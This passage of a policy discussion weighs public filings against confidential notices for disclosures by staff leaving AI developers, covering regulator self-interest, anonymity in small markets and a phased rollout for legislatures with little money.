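Public filing alone is better for opinions about the industry, which contain no secrets and don't need an inspector to look into them. It also suits the basic facts of a senior departure, such as a head of safety's last day, because the news will get out anyway. Public filing is also better when the concern is that the regulator ignored a warning, because the regulator shouldn't decide whether to publish a complaint about itself.

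A confidential notice alone makes more sense when any public version would be dangerous, such as when the whole concern is a working method for getting weapons advice out of a model. It also makes more sense in a country with one developer and two or three departures a year, where readers could identify the author even from a summary or a redacted claim. In both cases, someone outside the regulator should still read the files, because the public will not see them.

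A legislature with little money might also do better to start with confidential notices and a yearly count, and add the public part once the regulator is meeting its deadlines. Starting with publication and switching to confidentiality later would be much harder, because people who had already filed couldn't take their statements back.
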